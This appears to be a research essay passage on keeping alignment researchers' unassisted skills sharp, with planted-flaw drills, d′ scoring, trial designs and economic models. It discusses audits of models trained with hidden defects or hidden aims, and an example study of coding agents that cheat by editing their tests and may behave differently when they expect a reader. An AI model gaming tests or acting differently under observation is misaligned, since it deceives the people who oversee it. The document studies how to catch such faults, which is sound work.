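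**Small experiment from scratch.** The researcher gets a description of an experiment and the data, writes the core code without AI, and compares the result with a known one. They may use ordinary documentation. Someone else should supply the logging and plotting code, since writing it teaches little. This format gives the clearest feedback because the result either matches or doesn't. It can take up to two days, so it suits newcomers better than senior researchers.

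**Planted flaws.** An organiser collects short reports and pieces of code and adds one flaw to some of them. The researcher has a few minutes to decide whether each one is flawed and, if so, to name the flaw. The organiser then explains the answer. The best source of flaws is the laboratory's record of its agents' mistakes, such as reporting only the best of many identical runs or training a model on its test questions. Invented flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, and researchers will learn an organiser's habits, so several people should write the flaws. A report that the organiser believes to be sound may contain a real flaw, so someone has to check apparent false alarms.

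**Blind audit.** One colleague trains a small model, sometimes giving it a hidden defect, such as worse advice for users who mention a particular company. Another has a day or more to find out whether the model has a defect and what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran such an exercise. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams that did not know what the aim was. Three teams found it, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. The teams used AI-based tools freely, so an unassisted version would be harder. This is the most realistic of the five formats and the most expensive, and a laboratory could probably run it only once or twice a year. Some of the models should have no defect, because auditors who know that something is wrong, like pilots who expect an engine to fail, get less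 realistic practice.

**Session without notice.** At a random time, the organiser switches off a researcher's AI tools for two hours, and the researcher carries on with the same task. How much worse they do than in scheduled sessions shows how much they depend on preparation. Similarly, pilots who had just practised a stall did worse when one came as a surprise. The drawbacks are that the session interrupts real work, perhaps just before a deadline, and mainly tests how well researchers cope when their tools fail. An easier version would be to wait for an AI service to fail and ask people afterwards what they could not do.

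### What airports learned from false weapons

Airport screeners, like researchers reviewing AI work that is usually sound, rarely see the problems they are looking for. A screener may never see a real gun or bomb in hand luggage. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. Screeners get practice, feedback and a score while they do their ordinary work.

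Laboratory experiments suggest why this could help. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners. From further experiments in 2007, the group concluded that people who rarely see a target can still distinguish it but become less willing to report it. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept performing well through stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

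That result supports planted-flaw sessions in which about half the items are faulty, even though real faults may be much rarer. But spotting a tool in a picture takes seconds, and the volunteers went back to rare targets straight after practising. Nobody has shown that the effect would last two weeks or apply to reading an experiment. The experiments also don't show how many real weapons the false ones help screeners catch, because real weapons are too rare to measure this.

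A laboratory could copy airports more closely by planting flaws in the results that researchers review every day. This would test whether people notice faults when they aren't looking for them, which a scheduled session can't do. It is also riskier, because a forgotten fault in a real experiment could influence a decision about releasing a model, whereas the airport software removes its false weapon within seconds. The organiser would need to record every planted fault and reveal each one within a day, before anyone uses the result.

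### A half-day session

Another proposal is for each researcher to spend four hours every two weeks on unassisted practice, which is 5% of an 80-hour fortnight. The interval is a guess informed by the refresher trials, which tested physical routines.

The organiser picks a question that the laboratory has already tested by experiment, and a researcher who has not seen the result. For example, the question might be whether a coding agent cheats less, such as by editing the tests its program has to pass, when its instructions say a person will read its work. If it does, the laboratory cannot rely on the agent's behaviour under observation to predict how it behaves unobserved.

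| Minutes | What the researcher does | What the organiser scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Reads the question, with all AI tools off | Nothing |
| 10–70 | Writes a design and predictions | Six parts of the design, 0 to 2 points each |
| 70–130 | Codes a check that detects whether an agent edited the tests | How many of 20 stored runs it classifies correctly |
| 130–140 | Takes a break | Nothing |
| 140–180 | Judges eight short reports, with the answer after each | Faults found and false alarms |
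| 180–220 | Reads the AI's design and code, then the real result | Errors in the predictions |
| 220–240 | Writes down what to practise next | Nothing |

The written design might run to one page:

- *Hypothesis:* the agent edits the tests less often when its instructions say that a person will read its work.
- *Comparison:* one group of runs gets that sentence and another gets a neutral sentence of the same length, because any extra instruction might change the agent's behaviour.
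- *Measurement:* a program checks whether the test files changed, and the researcher reads 25 runs in case the agent cheated in some other way.
- *Number of runs:* 100 with each sentence.
- *Prediction:* the agent edits the tests in 30% of the neutral runs and 20% of the others. The researcher is 80% sure that the drop is between 2 and 18 points.
- *What could mislead:* the agent may give up more often when it expects a reader, which would leave it fewer chances to cheat.

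The organiser has asked an AI system for a design beforehand, using the same question, headings and length. A colleague scores both designs without being told who wrote which, though the AI's style may give it away. Suppose the AI asks for 300 runs with each sentence but leaves out the neutral sentence. The AI is right about the number of runs, because by the standard calculation 100 runs with each sentence would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%, and an 80% chance requires about 290. But the researcher was right to include the neutral sentence, because without it a drop might be due to the longer instructions.

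Both designs may get the same total score, so the researcher records what each one missed. If over several months the researcher keeps underestimating the number of runs needed and the AI keeps leaving out a comparison, the researcher knows what to study and what to look for in the AI's work. If the AI's designs contain everything that the researcher's do, the laboratory has a reason to spend this hour on planted flaws instead.

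The predictions take longer to judge. A researcher who makes one prediction in each session will have about 24 after a year. If the researcher's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 19 of them should contain the real result. A researcher whose ranges contain it only 12 times is overconfident.

The laboratory should record who attends but show individual scores only to the researcher, and judge the scheme by group averages. If others can see their scores, researchers may avoid hard questions, much as flight-data monitoring discouraged pilots from flying by hand.

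### Scoring detection with d′

Counting the faults that someone finds isn't enough, because a person who calls every report faulty finds them all. Psychologists who study detection use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which also takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty reports that the person calls faulty, and F is the share of sound reports that they call faulty. The function z converts a share into a distance from the mean of the normal distribution, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

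For a researcher with 70% hits and 20% false alarms, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36, or about 1.4. The table compares this researcher with three others. The last column gives −(z(H) + z(F))/2, which is negative for researchers who readily call something faulty and positive for those who hesitate to.

| Researcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Reluctance to call a fault |
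|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 |

Researcher B finds far more faults than C but is slightly worse at telling faulty reports from sound ones. D can't tell them apart at all. C is reluctant to call a report faulty, a tendency that Wolfe's group found when targets were rare. C would probably gain more from feedback on missed faults than from lessons in statistics.

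Someone who finds every fault has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Scorers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound reports. The organiser should vary the number of faulty reports between two and six out of eight, so that nobody can work out the last answers by counting.

One session gives almost no information about an individual's skill. With four faulty and four sound reports, a d′ of 1.4 has a margin of error of about ±1.9. After 24 sessions, or 192 reports, the margin is about ±0.4. Ten researchers would together judge that many reports in three sessions, so the laboratory could track the group's skill long before it could reliably measure any one person's.

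A researcher can correctly answer "faulty" by luck or for the wrong reason, so the organiser should separately count how often the researcher names the right fault.

The same reports can go to an AI reviewer. Suppose the researcher misses 30% of the faults and the AI misses 10%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 3%. If the researcher also misses every fault that the AI misses, together they still miss 10%, and the researcher adds nothing. A laboratory should keep the reports that its AI reviewer gets wrong and include more of them in later sessions, because those contain the faults that people most need to catch.

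### A trial that would test the scheme

A laboratory could follow the plan for years without learning whether it works, because researchers who enjoy the sessions would attend more and probably score better anyway. The same may be true of pilots who enjoy hand-flying. A randomised trial would avoid this bias. Anthropic has already randomised software developers to work with or without AI, although it tested them on the same day and so did not measure longer-term effects.

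The trial proposed here would assign researchers from several laboratories to one of three groups for a year:

1. Half-day sessions without AI, as described above.
2. The same sessions, questions and feedback, but with AI tools allowed throughout.
3. No sessions.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether working without AI matters, and comparing the second and third shows whether the time and feedback matter regardless of AI. The organisers would randomise junior and senior researchers separately, since juniors may be learning a skill that seniors only need to keep.

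Everyone would take the same kind of test at the start, after six months, after a year and six months after the sessions end. Each test would contain 60 short reports, half faulty, and the main outcome would be d′ when working without AI. People who had no part in running the sessions would write the test, using kinds of fault that the sessions did not cover. Otherwise the trial might show only that people had learned a list of faults. Each researcher would also review one complete project by an AI agent, with AI tools allowed, because a laboratory ultimately cares about how well people and AI check work together.

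The number of people needed depends on the smallest improvement worth having. A rise in d′ of 0.4 would increase the share of faults researcher A finds from 70% to about 82%, with no more false alarms. If researchers' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is a guess, the trial needs about 48 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. The three groups would need 144 people in total, or about 170 to allow for dropouts. Few laboratories employ that many alignment researchers, so several would have to take part. A trial with only the first two groups would need two-thirds as many people but couldn't show whether the sessions were better than no sessions.

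The participants will know which group they are in, and some in the third group may practise on their own, so the organisers should ask everyone how much unaided work they do. The organisers should also keep everyone in their assigned group when analysing the results, whether or not they attended. Otherwise the results would leave out the busiest researchers, who would skip sessions.

If the first two groups do equally well and both beat the third, researchers should keep the sessions and use AI in them. If all three do equally well, the laboratory can end the sessions and let researchers use the half-days for other work. A fall in the third group's scores over the year would be the first direct measurement of skill decay in alignment researchers.

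## What unassisted practice costs and why competition discourages it

Four hours of practice every two weeks take up 5% of a researcher's working time. The laboratory loses the work the researcher would have done with AI in those hours, and this loss grows as AI improves.

Suppose AI lets a researcher do m times as much in an hour. Four hours of exercises then cost as much as eight hours of work by hand if AI doubles output, and 16 hours if AI quadruples it. If the researcher does real work by hand instead, some output survives, and the share lost is

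loss = u(m − 1)/m

where u is the share of time spent without AI. With u at 5%, the loss is 2.5% when AI doubles output and 3.75% when AI quadruples it. However good AI becomes, the loss stays below 5%, provided nobody else has to wait for the researcher. AI agents can keep running while the researcher practises, but if they stop to wait for a decision, four hours away hold up their work too.

### How much of the work AI now does

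Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites a lower estimate from the company's August risk report, that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

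Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work across all of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or took a larger role, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

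Anthropic based these ratings on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how people and AI did each task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so Anthropic's own AI assessed how much of the work its AI had done. The index covers AI development in general, so the share for alignment research may differ.

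### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers outside evidence on how much AI adds, from a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer gave the company a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month.

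Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as a near-ideal case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

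At that company, 5% of a developer's time equaled about one pull request a month in early 2025 and about two a month in early 2026. A manager with a target to meet would notice the missing pull requests, but the target did not measure how well people were checking the code.

Human review did become less thorough. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses undiscovered faults.

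Human review has declined less broadly in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among accounts that the paper calls fleet operators, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so a few heavy users may account for much of the decline.

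### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that many developers are now reluctant to work without AI, even for pay. In August 2025 it began an experiment that paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

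More developers declined to take part in METR's later study than in its earlier one because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

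These choices made the measurement unreliable. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the earlier study, and 4% less for the new recruits, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones that AI would have helped most.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI in METR's study suggests that a voluntary practice scheme would tend to attract the people who depend on AI least. But METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off, and it asked for ten times the share of unaided work that half a day of practice a fortnight would require. One developer left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. A laboratory could avoid that problem by using short exercises instead of whole projects.

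### A model of what an employer chooses

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask how much a profit-seeking firm would keep its workers involved when AI does the job better. In their model, the firm decides in each of two periods how much of the work to route through the worker. They call this engagement, h, which runs from 0 (AI does everything it can) to 1. The worker has skill s, the share of a standard workload that they complete correctly alone. The AI completes a larger share, α, when it works, and it fails with probability π. Expected output is

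output = (1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

The first part covers the times when the AI works. Because s is below α, engaging the worker reduces output, and δ determines by how much. The last part covers the times when the AI fails and the worker does everything alone.

Engagement also changes the worker's skill:

skill gained = φhπ(1 − π)(α − s)

skill lost = γ(1 − h)(1 − π)(α − s)

Here φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of erosion. The term π(1 − π) means that people learn most from an AI that works only some of the time, because they need its successes to learn from and its failures to practice alone.

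Skill stays level when the gain equals the loss. The terms (1 − π) and (α − s) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving φhπ = γ(1 − h), which gives

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

As the AI fails less often, π falls and the engagement needed to preserve skill rises. Better AI therefore makes practice more necessary but also scarcer, as Bainbridge argued.

The table uses values from one of Singh and colleagues' examples (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5, δ = 0.05), with an AI that completes half the workload when it works and a worker who completes a quarter of it alone. The failure rate is the same in both periods. The results follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

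| How often the AI fails | Engagement that preserves skill | Output lost by engaging that much | Engagement the firm chooses in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.57 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 2.2% | 0 |

Preserving skill costs little in this example, but the firm stops paying for it as the AI improves. Extra skill earns the firm money only when the AI fails, but the firm always pays a more skilled worker a higher wage. In the last period, the firm never engages a worker who is less skilled than the AI, because it has no later period to prepare for.

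Anthropic's data suggest how fast π can fall. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks the company's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. If every other session counts as a failure, π fell from 0.74 to 0.24, and the engagement needed to preserve skill rose from about 0.45 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because a Claude model judged the sessions, and a session that fell short of success could still have produced useful work.

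### What it costs to set cases aside

Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings as one way to raise engagement but do not model them separately, though their equations can be extended to do so. If a firm switches the AI off for a share u of cases, the worker does those cases alone, as when the AI fails. The effective failure rate rises from π to π + u(1 − π), and the worker needs less engagement in the remaining cases. But the firm loses the AI's extra output on every case for which it switches the AI off.

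The table continues the example with an AI that fails 5% of the time.

| Cases done without AI | Engagement needed in the other cases | Total output lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 0.71 | 11% |
| 42% | 0.57 | 21% |

With these values, setting cases aside to preserve skill loses more output than keeping people involved in AI-assisted work. The result depends on δ. If a worker's involvement slowed the AI ten times as much (δ = 0.5, which the paper uses in another example), the firm would lose about 22% of output with or without a 5% set-aside.

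Setting aside 5% of cases for unaided work does almost nothing to preserve skill if the worker pays no attention to the rest. Learning in the model is proportional to engagement, so the worker's skill would fall from 0.25 to 0.182 in one period, compared with 0.179 with no cases set aside. This fits the Polish endoscopists, whose detection rate fell even though they did nearly half their examinations unaided, assuming the software caused the fall.

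Nobody has measured γ or φ for researchers, so the percentages only illustrate how the parts of the model relate. The extension also treats a practice session like any other case in which the AI is absent. Sessions with immediate feedback might teach more per hour, which would raise φ and reduce the engagement needed elsewhere.

### Skills that researchers can take to another employer

Firms have a further reason to underinvest when their workers can leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm will not pay for general training, meaning training in skills equally useful elsewhere. Once trained, a worker can get a higher wage from any employer, so the firm must match that wage or lose the worker, and it earns nothing back either way. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Designing sound experiments is a general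 skill because every AI laboratory needs people who can do it.

Singh and colleagues find that job mobility can lead firms to engage workers either less or more. They model two identical firms that pay the same wage for the same skill, so a firm can attract workers only by offering a job that builds their skills. If workers care little about building skills, each firm engages them no more than a firm without rivals would, and often less, as Becker's argument predicts. If workers care a great deal, a firm may engage them even in the last period, when a firm without rivals would not.

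Mobility can also change who gets practice. A firm without rivals engages its least skilled workers most, because they are the cheapest to bring to a useful standard. Firms competing for staff tend to engage workers whose skill is close to the AI's, since this reduces output less and raises the workers' future wages more. In a laboratory, that would favour established researchers over the newcomers most at risk of never-skilling.

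It is uncertain whether researchers would choose a job for its practice time. METR's developers disliked working by hand, but people can value a skill and still dislike practising it. Firms that can compete on pay also have less need to compete on training. Singh and colleagues report that their main results held in a numerical test that allowed firms to pay bonuses.

In their model, a firm can also profit from another's training. In one example, a firm that engages its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, and an identical firm that does not engage them at all earns 7.732, or 3.6% more. Workers choose between the firms again in the second period, so the firm that did no training benefits from skills that its rival paid for. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period, far more often than a laboratory would accept, so the size of the advantage means little, but the incentive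 to leave training to a rival remains.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026) reach a related conclusion about individual workers. In their model, a manager who weighs the long-term consequences may still choose a level of AI use that eventually erodes workers' skills. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), they call this an augmentation trap when it leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes than they would have been without AI. The trap can arise when the manager plans over a shorter period than the worker's career, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker.

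A laboratory racing to release its next model might meet both conditions. Its project leads may plan six months ahead, while a new researcher needs the skill for 30 years.

Skill loss is hard to see in a firm's accounts, because AI raises output in the short run whether or not workers are losing skills. *The Capability Transfer* therefore supports regular testing without AI. It argues that such testing matters even more for a whole cohort of new staff than for one worker, because no individual's output reveals that a cohort has stopped learning.

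*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) also suggests that workers carry most of this risk. It sorts scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work, and about a fifth involve eroding capability. Of those, 97% arise where AI assists people rather than replacing them. Most of these describe people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The scenarios are not observed cases, so the percentages do not show how often the problem occurs.

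### The value of a person who checks

In Singh and colleagues' model, a worker's skill matters only as a fallback and for its value in the labour market. The AI either works or fails openly. While it works, involving a less skilled person only lowers output, and nobody ever catches a mistake. The model therefore leaves out alignment researchers' main reason to practise, which is to be able to find faults in results that look sound.

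Suppose ten researchers supervise 1,000 AI-run experiments a year, ten of which contain a serious hidden fault. If unassisted practice raised the share of these faults they found from 70% to 82%, they would catch 1.2 more each year. Practising for 5% of their time would use half a researcher-year, so each extra fault caught would take about five months of one person's work. That would be worthwhile if the fault would otherwise help a dangerous model pass its safety tests, but not if it would only spoil a minor paper.

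Better AI also increases the work needed to catch each extra fault. If only two experiments in 1,000 contained such a fault, catching each extra one would take about two years of one person's work. The benefit might also shrink if AI took over more of the judgement. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the person's choice in 51% of cases, and that of the best April 2026 model in 64%. Anthropic picked only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the result does not show that the AI has better judgement overall.

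People already see only a small part of what the agents do. According to Raj, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. A reviewer's error therefore matters more than it would if people read everything.

### Who could require practice

An employer can act fastest, because it needs nobody else's agreement. Singh and colleagues list several possible rules, such as requiring people to complete a number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before they consult it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Such rules take minutes rather than half-days and keep people at their ordinary work, which appears cheaper in the model than setting cases aside. But an employer's rule is fragile if its managers also reward output. Airlines, for example, permit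 hand-flying and then penalise pilots for imprecision.

Funders can solve the problem Becker described, because they want the field to have skilled people, wherever they work. On a grant that pays a researcher $150,000 a year, 5% of working time costs $7,500. A funder could pay that amount explicitly and ask for results from a test taken without AI. Training programmes could make the same test a condition of finishing. Both measures would reach newcomers and independent researchers but not the permanent staff of large laboratories, and a programme's influence ends when its participants leave.

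A standard shared by the main laboratories would reach those staff and remove most of the advantage of letting a rival do the training. Each laboratory would need a way to confirm that the others were complying. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. Such evaluators could ask researchers at each laboratory to find hidden faults in the same set of reports, then publish the average scores. Scores would be harder to fake than attendance records, and they would show a decline in checking skill that output figures miss.

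AI companies may find it difficult to agree on a practice standard. Ghaffary reported that in September 2026 their leaders disagreed about how to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators. But a practice standard would require much less of companies than a slowdown, and would fit with the evaluators that Anthropic and Zuckerberg both support.

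Regulation is the only one of these approaches that could bind a laboratory that refused to join. Alignment researchers are not licensed, but a government could regulate the laboratory instead, for example by requiring the people who approve a model's safety evidence to pass a test on finding hidden faults. The laboratory would then decide how much practice its staff needed. Such a law looks unlikely soon in the United States, where President Trump rejected the idea of new rules after Amodei's call. Nobody has yet tested how much practice researchers need, so a law that fixed the number of practice hours would have no evidence behind it.
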